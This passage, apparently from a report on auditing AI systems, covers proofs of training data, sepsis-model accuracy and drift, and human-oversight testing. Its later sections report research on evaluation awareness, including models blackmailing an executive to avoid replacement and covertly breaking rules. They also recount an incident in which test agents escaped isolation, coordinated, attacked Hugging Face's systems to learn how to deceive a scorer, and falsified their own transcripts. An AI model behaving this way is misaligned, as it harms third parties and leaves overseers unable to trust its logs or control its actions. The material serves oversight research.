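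The researchers tested this on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, which they trained on 8.8 billion tokens, and on three public models with up to 1 billion parameters. The effect was stronger in larger models but weaker near the end of training. The test needs only about 1 percent of the records in each segment. The test and the recalculation of the seed together take 1.3 percent of the original training computation, not counting any re-run segments.

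They then simulated several kinds of false transcript:

| What the developer does | How the auditor can detect it |
|---|---|
| Joins the early checkpoints of one run to the late checkpoints of another | The weights jump, and the later checkpoints show no memory of the earlier data |
| Smooths over the jump with invented checkpoints | The invented checkpoints show no memorisation of the data listed for them |
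| Lists records that it did not use | Memorisation fails to rise for too many of the listed records |
| Trains on much undeclared data in a few segments | The weights change unusually far, and re-running those segments gives a different result |
| Trains on a little undeclared data in a few segments | Only by happening to re-run one of those segments |

The memorisation test cannot detect undeclared data directly, because the auditor does not have that data to test. When Choi and colleagues mixed 5 percent program code into a segment of ordinary web text, the test did not detect it. An unusual change in the weights revealed the addition, and re-running the segment confirmed the difference. A smaller addition might not stand out. The 250 poisoned documents that were enough to plant a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' models would make up about 0.05 percent of one GPT-2 segment if each were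 1,000 tokens long. Choi and colleagues therefore acknowledge that their method cannot yet detect copyright violations or backdoors.

This is a serious limitation for the newspaper, because its articles are a tiny part of any large training set. The method is better suited to claims about large amounts of data, for example that a developer trained a model only on licensed books. It also does not work for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for its own answers, because nobody can fix the order of data that does not exist yet. Developers use reinforcement learning in the later stages of training many chatbots, so the method could cover only part of those chatbots' training.

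The method offers no mathematical guarantee, either. Choi and colleagues present it as an opening proposal and expect others to find new attacks. For example, a developer might use a lower learning rate than it reported so that undeclared data changes the weights less.

### Trade secrets and personal data

Planas Bou reports that developers had mostly refused to reveal their training data, calling it a trade secret. According to Mondaq's article on AB 2013, they regard how they select, mix and clean data as a "secret recipe" that competitors could copy.

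This objection has some force against publishing the exact proportions of a training mixture. It is weaker against naming the websites a company crawled, because a site's owner can already see visits from crawlers that identify themselves. Companies may have another reason to keep these names private. The Law Society of Ireland points out that disclosures in the EU could expose developers to legal claims in other countries.

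Under Recital 107 of the EU AI Act, the public summary of training data should take trade secrets into account by being broad in scope rather than technically detailed, for example by listing the main datasets and describing the other sources. An auditor bound to secrecy can see more than the public without revealing anything to competitors.

Personal data raises a separate problem, because an auditor who reads hospital records or private messages may breach the privacy of people who never agreed to an audit. Choi and colleagues suggest running the checks on a cluster that both the auditor and the developer trust. The cluster would be air-gapped, meaning its computers have no outside connection. The auditor would receive only hashes of the data and weights. The developer would load the full files onto the cluster, where the auditor's program would compare them with the hashes and report the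 results.

Choi and colleagues also suggest arranging the hashes in a Merkle tree, so that the developer can reveal some records without the rest. The developer hashes the records in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs until one value remains. With a billion records, this takes about 30 rounds. To prove one record belongs to the dataset, the developer shows the record and about 30 other hashes, which reveal practically nothing about the remaining records. The auditor combines the record with these hashes and checks that they produce the final value.

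Somebody has to pay for the cluster, and its hardware must be able to repeat the training closely enough. If the developer uses specialised or very expensive equipment, the auditor may be unable to obtain it. Choi and colleagues suggest that the developer could then re-run a chosen segment itself and save checkpoints more often. The auditor would check these in the same way until the remaining pieces are small enough to repeat.

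### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

With a zero-knowledge proof of training, the auditor would not need to see the data or repeat any of the work. The developer publishes commitments to the dataset, the starting weights and the final weights, then proves that running a stated training program on the committed data turns the starting weights into the final ones. The proof reveals neither the data nor the weights, and it covers every step, so the auditor does not have to pick segments at random. If the developer had trained on one additional document during the run, it could not produce a valid proof for the declared dataset and those final weights without breaking the cryptography.

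Researchers have demonstrated such proofs on small networks. *zkDL* (2023) describes the first system designed specifically for deep learning. The system took less than a second to prove each weight update, with 64 examples per update, for a network with eight layers and 10 million parameters. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) cites a 2024 paper on the same problem, *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*.

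Proving the training of a commercial language model would take much longer, and the time can be roughly estimated. A model with 8 billion parameters is 800 times larger than the one in *zkDL*. If the proof took a full second per update for the smaller network and the time grew only with the number of parameters, each update of the larger model would take 800 seconds to prove. A run of 18,000 updates, as in Choi and colleagues' GPT-2 experiment, would take about five and a half months. Language models also process hundreds of thousands of tokens per update, which would add to the time, but faster methods and more machines would reduce it.

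In 2023 *Contextual Confidence and Generative AI* said that research on verifiable training proofs was at an early stage and that developers usually made general, unverifiable claims about their data instead. The EU summaries with the lowest grades still make claims of this kind. However, a bank with a small credit model could reasonably consider a proof of training, especially if the training data is too sensitive to show to an outsider.

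### Data outside the declared run

A valid proof covers one training run, but a developer may have trained the model on other data before or after it. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) describes this problem for a proposed public trust that would license data to developers. A developer could train a model on text it had secretly copied from the web before continuing with the trust's data. If it declared only the second stage, every declared step could be genuine, but the declaration would leave out the copied text.

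Under Choi and colleagues' procedure, the auditor can rule out earlier training by recalculating the seed and checking that it produces the declared starting weights. But many developers start from another company's model. The bank that offers the loan assistant may know everything about the 5,000 loan files it used to adapt a language model but nothing about the trillions of tokens the original developer used. WilmerHale notes that the EU template requires a company that significantly modifies a model to report only the data it used for the modification. In such cases, the auditor needs a separate record from the original developer.

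To rule out later training, the auditor can compare the hash of the last declared checkpoint with the hash of the model customers use. If the developer quantised the model in between, it has to provide a record of that step too.

Data can also influence a model without appearing in its training files. A developer might train one model on pirated books, have it write a million summaries, and train a second model only on the summaries. A proof of what the second model was trained on would correctly show no pirated books. In the subliminal-learning experiments, one model passed on traits to another through sequences of numbers. The auditor therefore needs to know which model produced any synthetic data and what that model was trained on, which may include the output of yet another model.

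A proof about declared data cannot establish that undeclared data never existed. To rule that out, the auditor needs other evidence, such as the developer's purchases, its storage and computing records, and statements from its staff.

### Whether the developer had permission

Even a complete and correct record of the training data does not show that the developer had the right to use the data. Alder's licensed loan file and Birch's stolen copy have the same hashes, so Alder and Birch could produce equally valid proofs of training.

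The supplier can help close this gap by signing the hash of each file it delivers, together with the customer's name and the terms of use. Alder could then show the auditor the credit bureau's signature, while Birch would have to forge one or admit that it has none. The auditor still has to check whether the bureau had the right to license the records and whether the licence covered the training. For example, a contract may let a bank use the records to assess its own borrowers but not to train a model that it sells to other banks.

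Signatures are harder to obtain for web pages, because a developer may copy pages from millions of sites without a contract with any of them. The developer can log when its crawler visited each page and what rules the site had published for crawlers at the time, which helps an auditor check whether the crawler obeyed those rules. The log doesn't show whether the site had the right to share the page. A site may have copied an article from a newspaper without permission, and a pirate library can allow every crawler to visit. The auditor has to trace the article back to the newspaper and ask what it agreed to.

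## Performance and human oversight after deployment

Even a complete record of a model's training would not tell a hospital how well the model will work on its own patients. Accuracy is a relation between a model $f$ and the setting $P$ in which people use it:

$$A(f,P)=\Pr_{(x,y)\sim P}\left[f(x)=y\right],$$

where $x$ is a person's data and $y$ is what really happens to that person. An explanation describes only $f$, so it can be the same at two hospitals where the model's accuracy differs.

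*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared four American health systems, where between 2.2 and 7.1 percent of patients developed sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. If a model flagged 60 percent of the patients who develop sepsis and 10 percent of those who don't, about 31 percent of its alerts would be right at the highest of these rates and about 12 percent at the lowest. Under a rule that at least one alert in five must be right, the same model would therefore pass in one health system and fail in another.

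Whether a model improves decisions also depends on its setting, because a correct warning is of little use to a doctor who has already started treatment. Human oversight depends on the setting too, because the people who are supposed to catch the model's errors differ between workplaces.

### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems sells the software in which many American hospitals keep their patient records. In 2018 it released a sepsis model that hundreds of hospitals adopted. The model was a logistic regression that added up weighted items from a patient's record and converted the sum into a risk score from 0 to 100. It updated the score several times an hour, and each hospital chose the score that would trigger an alert.

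Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83 for its sepsis model, according to *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a news release from the University of Michigan's health policy institute (IHPI). Here the AUC measures how reliably patients with sepsis score higher than patients without it, and guessing would again give 0.5. When Karandeep Singh and his colleagues tested the model at the university's hospital, Michigan Medicine, they found an AUC of 0.63.

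Their 2021 study covered 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. At the hospital's alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays, or 18 percent, but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, about two thirds. Of the flagged stays, 12 percent involved sepsis, so staff would have had to examine about eight patients to find one case. Among the patients with sepsis, the model flagged only 183 whom clinicians had not given antibiotics in time.

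The two AUCs differed partly because Epic and Singh's team defined sepsis differently. Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset from when a clinician intervened. Singh's team used a definition closer to those of the government health insurer Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Singh considered Epic's definition imprecise and of little clinical meaning, though he did not call its analysis wrong. Under an audit criterion that required only "an AUC of at least 0.75 for sepsis", both sides could have claimed to be right.

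The timing of the scores made an even larger difference. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) examined 77,582 stays at Michigan Medicine and counted the model's predictions in three ways. The strictest count included only predictions made before clinicians first showed that they suspected sepsis by ordering antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test.

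| Predictions counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, until the patient left hospital | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before clinicians showed any suspicion | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

By the strictest measure, the model did no better than chance. In 84.8 percent of sepsis cases, one of these orders came before the patient met the definition of sepsis, which means that many apparently early warnings repeated what the doctors already suspected.

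The early predictions were also harder because the records contained less information at that stage. To allow for this, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that ignored clinicians' orders. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, but Epic's fell further. This suggests that Epic's model depended more on what clinicians had already done.

### What a feature attribution would have shown

Feature attribution is exact for the weighted sum in a logistic regression such as Epic's model, whose inputs included antibiotic orders. If an antibiotic order had a weight of 0.7, it would have roughly doubled the model's estimate of the odds of sepsis, since $e^{0.7}\approx 2$. An auditor who saw antibiotics ranked among the top factors for many alerts would have had good reason to ask whether the alerts came too late.

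The attribution could not have shown whether the alert told doctors anything new. One hospital's nurses might give antibiotics to every feverish patient on arrival, while another hospital's doctors might order them only after recognising sepsis. Two patients with identical records showing antibiotics, one at each hospital, would get the same score and the same attribution. The alert may be news at the first hospital, but the doctor at the second already knows the patient has sepsis.

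Attributions would not have revealed the 1,709 missed cases either. An attribution shows which inputs kept a patient's score low, but the auditor has to learn from the later medical record that the patient had sepsis. Attributions also don't show how many alerts nurses receive in a shift, because that is a fact about the hospital.

### A better model, with the same dependence on its setting

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses decision trees instead of the weighted sum, and hospitals can tune it on their own past patients. According to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it in August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

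Wong and colleagues compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The first version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the systems, and the second's from 0.82 to 0.92. The second version was better at every site, and it still performed well above chance when the researchers counted only predictions made before clinicians showed suspicion.

The model's alerts were still mostly false. With the threshold set to catch 60 percent of sepsis cases, between 13 and 26 percent of flagged patients had sepsis. Staff would have had to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each one followed by sepsis within 12 hours. The threshold ranged from a score of 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a patient with a score of 20 would set off an alert at Michigan but not at Emory. The model also gives no reliable score in the first hour without a blood count, so the comparison,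 and therefore the AUC, left out 30.1 percent of Michigan's sepsis cases.

Each site had tuned its own copy of the second version, so some of these differences may come from the models. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran one tuned copy on 198,494 visits at the Mass General Brigham hospitals without showing clinicians the scores. The AUC was 0.94 under a definition of sepsis based on Medicare's quality measure, 0.89 under the research definition used in training and 0.85 under the CDC's definition for public health statistics. The patients, the scores and any explanations of those scores were the same each time, but the model would have met a required AUC of 0.90 under only the first definition.

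### Drift and the design of an alarm

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. When the difference develops over time, researchers call it drift. The population may change, the outcome may become rarer, or a new treatment may mean that the same symptoms no longer lead to the same outcome. These changes do not alter the model's weights, so the explanation for any given record stays the same.

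In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted alerts from the first version of Epic's sepsis model before and after each hospital's first COVID-19 case. The share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9 to 21 percent within three weeks. Michigan Medicine switched the alerts off in April 2020, between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission, because nurses said there were too many.

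A monitoring program could have noticed the change sooner. It needs a baseline, a statistic to follow and a threshold for raising the alarm. The weekly counts from the 24 hospitals are detailed enough to try this out. In the eight weeks before the first cases, the average share of patients with an alert was 9.0 percent, and the weekly values had a standard deviation of 0.43 percentage points. A common rule raises the alarm when the share $p_t$ in week $t$ exceeds the baseline average $\bar p$ by more than three standard deviations $s$:

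$$p_t > \bar p + 3s = 9.0 + 3\times 0.43 \approx 10.3\ \text{percent}.$$

The share was 9.4 percent in the week of the first case and 10.6 percent in the week after, so the rule would have raised the alarm in the second week. The number of alerts would have been a worse statistic to monitor. Under the same rule, the limit would be 1,047 alerts a day, which the hospitals did not exceed until the fourth week because they had cancelled operations and had fewer patients. A single hospital would see larger random swings than 24 hospitals together, so its limit would be wider.

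A lower threshold catches smaller changes but raises more false alarms. If the weekly values followed a bell curve with a known average and spread, a limit of three standard deviations would give a false alarm about once in 740 weeks, and a limit of two about once in 44. Eight weeks are too few to estimate the spread well, so false alarms could be more frequent than this.

For small, lasting changes, analysts often use a cumulative sum, or CUSUM. It adds up each week's excess over the baseline, measured in standard deviations as $z_t$, after subtracting a small allowance:

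$$S_t=\max(0,\ S_{t-1}+z_t-0.5).$$

If alerts run one standard deviation too high every week, the sum grows by an average of 0.5 a week and reaches a limit of 4 after about eight weeks. The three-standard-deviation rule would take an average of 44 weeks to detect the same change.

These alarms measure how many alerts the model issues, and Wong and colleagues did not evaluate whether the additional alerts were correct. Many may have been, because the patients who remained in hospital were sicker than usual. An alert rate can also stay constant while accuracy falls. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) studied a score that the US Veterans Health Administration uses to find patients at high risk of hospitalisation or death within 90 days. Of the veterans in the top tenth of scores at the end of 2016, 18.3 percent had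 one of these outcomes. Four years later the figure was 14.3 percent, which meant about 18,000 more false positives among 5.5 million veterans. Counting flagged patients would not have revealed this decline, because the top tenth always contains a tenth of the patients.

The monitor can detect such a decline only once the outcomes are known. For the veterans' score this takes 90 days, and a bank may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays. The monitor then needs enough cases to distinguish a real decline from chance. At Michigan Medicine, where 12 percent of flagged stays involved sepsis, a fall to 8 percent would exceed three standard errors after about 600 flagged stays, or roughly four weeks at the rate in Singh's study. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* describes the resulting choice between indirect monitoring, which can miss changes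 that matter to patients, and direct monitoring, for which the outcome data may not be available.

### When alerts change the outcomes

Waiting for outcomes does not help if the model's alerts have changed them. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would go into shock without treatment. If doctors respond to the alerts and prevent half of these cases, the records show only 20, and the share of correct alerts appears to be 20 percent instead of 40. More effective treatment would lower the apparent share further.

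Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, propose a correction. Let $D$ be the bad outcome, $A$ an alert, and $CE$ the change in the overall rate of the outcome that the model has caused. The share of alerts that would have been right without any response to them is

$$P(D\mid A)-\frac{CE}{P(A)}.$$

In the example, the model prevented 20 cases among 1,000 patients, so $CE$ is −0.02. The formula gives $0.20+0.02/0.10=0.40$, the true share. $CE$ is hard to estimate because an analyst has to know how well the treatment works and account for every relevant difference between treated and untreated patients, which nobody can fully verify. Ansari and colleagues tested the method only in simulations. A hospital could avoid the problem by hiding the alerts for randomly chosen patients, but those patients might miss out on care. A silent trial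 before launch, like the one at Mass General Brigham, avoids both problems, but only until the hospital switches the alerts on.

Doctors' responses to alerts can also make a model look better than it is. The research definition of sepsis counts only patients for whom clinicians order cultures and antibiotics. If an alert leads a doctor to order both, a patient with organ trouble from another cause may be recorded as a sepsis case that the model predicted. Wong and colleagues checked for this in the four-system comparison and found that sepsis rates had not changed after the new version's launch, which makes a large effect unlikely.

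A model can stay accurate because it does harm. Suppose it predicts that certain patients will die even with treatment, so doctors stop treating them. The patients die, and the prediction appears correct. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* works out when this can happen, and concludes that a decline in a model's measured ability to separate high-risk from low-risk patients may be a sign that it is helping. An auditor therefore has to find out how people used the predictions before deciding what a change in accuracy means.

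### From an alarm to its cause

Explanations become more useful once monitoring has found a problem. If alerts double, an engineer can compare attributions from before and after the rise to learn which inputs account for the extra alerts. If most of the increase comes from one laboratory value, the hospital may have changed its equipment or units. Checking for such a change is much quicker than checking every input in turn.

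The Epic case gives some support to this use. Kamran and colleagues suspected the antibiotic inputs after measuring the model's poor early performance, and attributions could have led an engineer to the same suspicion. The second version did better, but Epic had also changed the type of model and introduced local tuning, so the improvement does not show how much harm the antibiotic inputs had done.

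The veterans' score shows the risk of stopping at the first plausible cause. Kolla and colleagues found 19 inputs whose distribution had changed markedly, including office visits and telephone consultations. When they retrained the model without these inputs, the decline was just as large. Their figures suggest a simpler cause. The model recognised about 48 percent of the veterans who went into hospital or died, at the start and end of the period, but the share of all veterans with these outcomes fell from 3.8 to 3.0 percent. Because the model flagged the same number of patients and there were fewer cases to find, more of the flags had to be wrong. The fall in cases accounts for almost the whole decline, and no attribution would have revealed it.

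### Whether explanations help people catch errors

Many organisations rely on a person to catch the model's mistakes. Explanations may help with this, since a loan officer who sees that a rejection rests on an outdated address can overrule it. But an explanation can also make wrong advice more convincing.

In controlled experiments, explanations have not reliably helped people notice a model's errors. In 2023 Sarah Jabbour and colleagues asked hospital clinicians to diagnose patients from written cases and X-rays, with predictions from a model that was sometimes deliberately biased. The biased predictions made the clinicians less accurate, and heat maps showing that the model relied on irrelevant parts of the X-ray did not clearly help them. In a 2025 experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, people answered factual questions with the help of a language model. Explanations made them more likely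 to accept the model's answers, whether right or wrong, but they accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself or the model supplied sources.

Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues obtained a more favourable result in 2023 with an AI that solved mazes. Explanations reduced people's reliance on its wrong answers when the maze was hard and the explanation made the answer much easier to check. This fits the other two experiments reasonably well, because anyone can see where a route drawn through a maze crosses a wall, but a heat map over an X-ray leaves the doctor with most of the diagnostic work.

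An auditor needs two rates to judge the effect. Let $e$ be the share of the model's recommendations that are wrong, $c$ the share of wrong ones that the overseer corrects, and $u$ the share of right ones that the overseer mistakenly overturns. The share of wrong final decisions is

$$e(1-c)+(1-e)u.$$

Suppose a model is wrong 10 percent of the time, and loan officers correct 60 percent of its errors but overturn 10 percent of its good recommendations. The final error rate is 13 percent, so the bank would make fewer mistakes without the officers. Suppose explanations then make the officers more trusting, so they correct only 50 percent of the errors but overturn only 5 percent of the good recommendations. The error rate falls to 9.5 percent. If the model drifts until 40 percent of its recommendations are wrong, the same explanations raise the error rate from 22 to 23 percent. Whether explanations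 help depends on how the officers respond to them and how often the model is wrong at the time.

### Testing people and system together

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk systems, which include those for credit scoring. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much, and override or stop it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways to check this. An auditor can go through a checklist of items such as staff training and a stop button, or measure whether staff notice and correct bad outputs.

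The checklist takes little effort to complete, but a bank could tick every box while its officers approve whatever the model recommends. Testing the officers and the model separately would not reveal this either. Suppose each is wrong on 10 percent of loan files when tested alone. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on only 1 percent of files, and the officers have a good chance of catching most of the model's mistakes. If they tend to err on the same difficult files, both may be wrong on nearly 10 percent. The auditor can tell these cases apart only by watching the officers work with the model.

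An auditor can test whether officers catch wrong recommendations by planting files with known wrong recommendations among their ordinary work, while making sure that no real applicant is affected. The auditor also has to count how often the officers overturn good recommendations, because a team that rejected every recommendation would catch every planted error. If the officers correct 30 of 50 planted errors, the true rate probably lies between about 46 and 73 percent, and the range is wider if a few officers handled most of the files. To find out whether explanations help, the auditor can show them to a randomly chosen half of the officers and compare the two groups.

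Langer and colleagues acknowledge that such tests are expensive, need people trained in experimental methods, and may not carry over from one workplace to another. It is also unclear how often to repeat them when the system or the staff changes. They suggest that auditors could begin with a checklist and add an experiment where the checklist's results are not clear enough. Some errors have no agreed right answer to test against, because experts define fairness in several ways that no system can satisfy at once. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) adds that there are no good benchmarks for how people and AI systems work together.

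The bank also has to decide in advance what rate of correction is good enough. Without a standard, as Langer and colleagues warn, it could later defend almost any arrangement as the best possible. Officers who can recognise the planted files may also check them more carefully than the rest. Auditors face the same problem with some AI models, which can recognise when they are being tested and behave differently.

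## Models that behave differently in tests and in use

An auditor would probably test the bank's loan assistant on invented applicants. If the language model behind it can distinguish them from real applicants, it may follow the lending rules in the test and break them in actual use. When a model recognises that someone is testing it, researchers call this evaluation awareness, whether or not the model mentions it.

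Test results may also fail to carry over to use when the model does not recognise that it is being tested. An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser and choosing each action after seeing the result of the last. With ten possible actions at each of 20 steps, there are $10^{20}$ possible sequences, and other agents on the same computers add more. Some agents in use will therefore reach situations that no test included.

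Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that good behaviour in tests cannot verify the absence of a hidden objective. A model that conceals its objective during every test produces the same results as a model that never had one, so tests cannot distinguish the two. They accept that tests are often good enough for narrower claims, such as a limit on demographic bias. They want auditors to add evidence from inside the model, though they do not think mechanistic interpretability is mature enough to verify the absence of a hidden objective on its own.

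### Asking, reading and probing

The simplest way to measure evaluation awareness is to ask the model. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to tell them apart. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. This method measures whether a model can recognise a test when asked, but the model may not consider the question unprompted.

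Researchers can also read the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested. In June 2025 Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic placed Claude Opus 4 in a fictional company where it could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. The model blackmailed the executive in 55.1 percent of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, but in only 6.5 percent of those in which it wrote that it was being tested. This does not prove that recognising the test prevented the blackmail, because the two groups of runs may have differed in other ways.

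In a September 2025 study, Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, trained two models, o3 and o4-mini, not to take covert actions such as secretly breaking a rule. The rate of these actions fell from 13 to 0.4 percent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 percent for o4-mini. But the models' reasoning also mentioned tests more often after the training. To find out whether this affected behaviour, the researchers altered the reasoning. Covert actions became rarer when the altered reasoning treated the situation as a test and more common when it did not. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear when there is no sign of a test.

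Developers have begun to report this problem in the system cards they publish with new models. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, also from September 2025, reported that the model voiced suspicion that it was being tested in about 13 percent of the conversations in an automated audit. The card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, described an inconclusive outside audit by Apollo. Apollo found no glaring misbehaviour in early versions of the model, but the model remarked on being tested so often that Apollo did not expect to learn much about its alignment without substantial further experiments.

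Written reasoning can leave out whatever influenced an answer, so counting remarks about being tested may miss recognition that isn't written down. A probe might detect it. In 2025 Jord Nguyen and colleagues trained linear probes on the activations of Llama 3.3 70B to separate test prompts from prompts in real use. The probes also classified existing safety tests as tests, which suggests that the model's activations distinguish these from ordinary requests. However, a probe may detect only that test prompts are tidier or more dramatic than real ones.

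According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), the OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam has warned in an open statement that evaluators are losing the ability to test models when the models believe nobody is watching.

### Suppressing the recognition of a test

Explanation methods are more useful here than for any other problem with test results. An auditor with white-box access can experiment on a model's computation to investigate whether recognising a test changes its behaviour.

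The researcher first runs the model on prompts that look like tests and on prompts that look like real use, and averages the activations in each group at one layer. The difference between the averages gives a direction $v$. During an actual test, the researcher subtracts a multiple of this direction from the model's activations $h$:

$$v = \bar h_{\text{test}} - \bar h_{\text{use}}, \qquad h' = h - \alpha v.$$

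The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. The researcher then runs the same test with and without the change and compares the model's behaviour.

In 2025, Tim Hua and colleagues checked this technique on a model whose behaviour they knew in advance. They had trained it to add type hints, which are optional notes in Python code, more often in tests than in real use, and had taught it that a certain cue in the prompt always meant a test. When they suppressed its recognition of tests, it wrote code as it would in real use, even with the cue in the prompt. They had calculated the direction used for this suppression from the original model, before the special training, so the technique did not require knowing what that training had added.

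Anthropic ran a similar experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5. In some tests, the model misbehaved more often when the researchers suppressed representations related to being tested, so its good behaviour depended partly on recognising the test. Anthropic still considered it better behaved than earlier Claude models. Sahar Abdelnabi and Ahmed Salem found in 2025 that the effect of recognising a test differs in size and direction between open-weight reasoning models, so an auditor cannot assume that it always makes a model look safer than it is.

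Suppose the bank's assistant breaks a lending rule in 1 of 200 tests, and in 11 of 200 when the auditor suppresses its recognition that it is being tested. If repeated tests show the same difference, the first result was too favourable. But 5.5 percent is not an estimate of how often the assistant will break the rule at the bank. The change to its activations may also have made it more error-prone in general. The auditor can check for this by adding a random vector of the same size to the activations instead and seeing whether errors rise as much. Even if they do not, the test applicants are invented, and real ones may bring problems that the auditor did not think of.

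If suppressing the assistant's recognition of tests does not change its behaviour, either the recognition has no effect on that behaviour or the auditor suppressed the wrong thing, since the network may represent the same information in another layer or direction. The auditor should therefore first confirm that the suppression makes the assistant mention tests less often, and that it works on a model like Hua's, for which the right result is known.

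### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn a known weakness in a program into a working attack on it. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone, without open access to the internet. Some found a way to exchange messages through a shared software service and also reached the internet. Between 11 and 13 July agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems, which had nothing to do with their assigned tasks.

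Three researchers then spent six days at OpenAI. Two came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one came from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and about 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95 percent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, without some of its usual safeguards.

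The attack happened under several unusual conditions, none of which would have been present in a short test of one agent on a solvable task. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 states that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks. These made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other. Agents were also more likely to join the board the longer OpenAI let them work. Other agents' behaviour also influenced them. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90 percent took part.

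### What the records revealed

METR's two main sources were a copy of the message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and written reasoning. The investigators could follow a request from one agent to the next by matching messages with the transcripts of the agents that wrote and read them. They needed both sources because the messages were often too cryptic to understand without the reasoning, and a single transcript did not show how hundreds of agents had divided the work.

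The records still had gaps. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the break-in. METR pointed out that the set was incomplete, and OpenAI later provided 1,196 from a broader search. The investigators then picked 100 messages at random and looked in the transcripts for the actions that had produced them. They concluded that they had a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board. The transcripts did not record the time of each action, so the investigators estimated the times and checked their method against 20 exact times from OpenAI.

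Some agents had also falsified their own records by making a transcript show one command while the computer ran another. METR found clear cases in 96 transcripts, about 7 percent, all of them obvious, small trials of the method. It found no subtler cases but cannot rule them out, because a successful falsification may leave no trace. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding unless the two reports refer to different logs. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication.

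Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators had AI agents do most of the analysis. These agents overlooked a large amount of data for one draft chart and reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, and METR is not confident that it would have noticed if the agents had lied.

### Why the agents attacked

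In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been looking for answers to the test in Hugging Face's datasets. OpenAI's August report also describes the attack as an attempt to find solutions. METR reached a somewhat different conclusion, that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring program worked so that they could deceive it.

METR based this partly on the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An AI classifier classified 97 of them as interested in the scoring program and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' attempts. It rated the scoring program as the main motive for about 60 percent, and solutions or attempts for about 30 percent. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications in detail, but the agents' actions support the conclusion. Some gave up their own chance of passing to send the others information about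 the scoring program.

The agents also wrongly believed that the scoring program would read their transcripts and reject any answer they had obtained by cheating. OpenAI had not switched on any such check, and the agents already knew how to produce the required answers, so they could have passed without attacking anyone. Their reasoning helps explain why they attacked, but an auditor would have to check OpenAI's settings to learn that the attack was unnecessary.

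The agents knew they were in a test, and many recognised that Hugging Face was off limits. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." At least one agent refused to take part for ethical reasons. In the experiment by Apollo and OpenAI, treating a situation as a test made models behave better, but here the agents' beliefs about how the test was scored gave them a reason to misbehave.

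It remains uncertain how far these motives extend beyond the test. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that there is now fairly strong evidence that current models do not cheat to pursue a very long-term goal. METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI reviewed its training records and found that attempts to probe forbidden parts of the system had increased during one of the research model's training runs. METR could not run new experiments on that model because OpenAI had restricted access to it after the incident. METR also could not explain why many of the agents suddenly stopped early on 12 July, so nobody knows what they would have done next.

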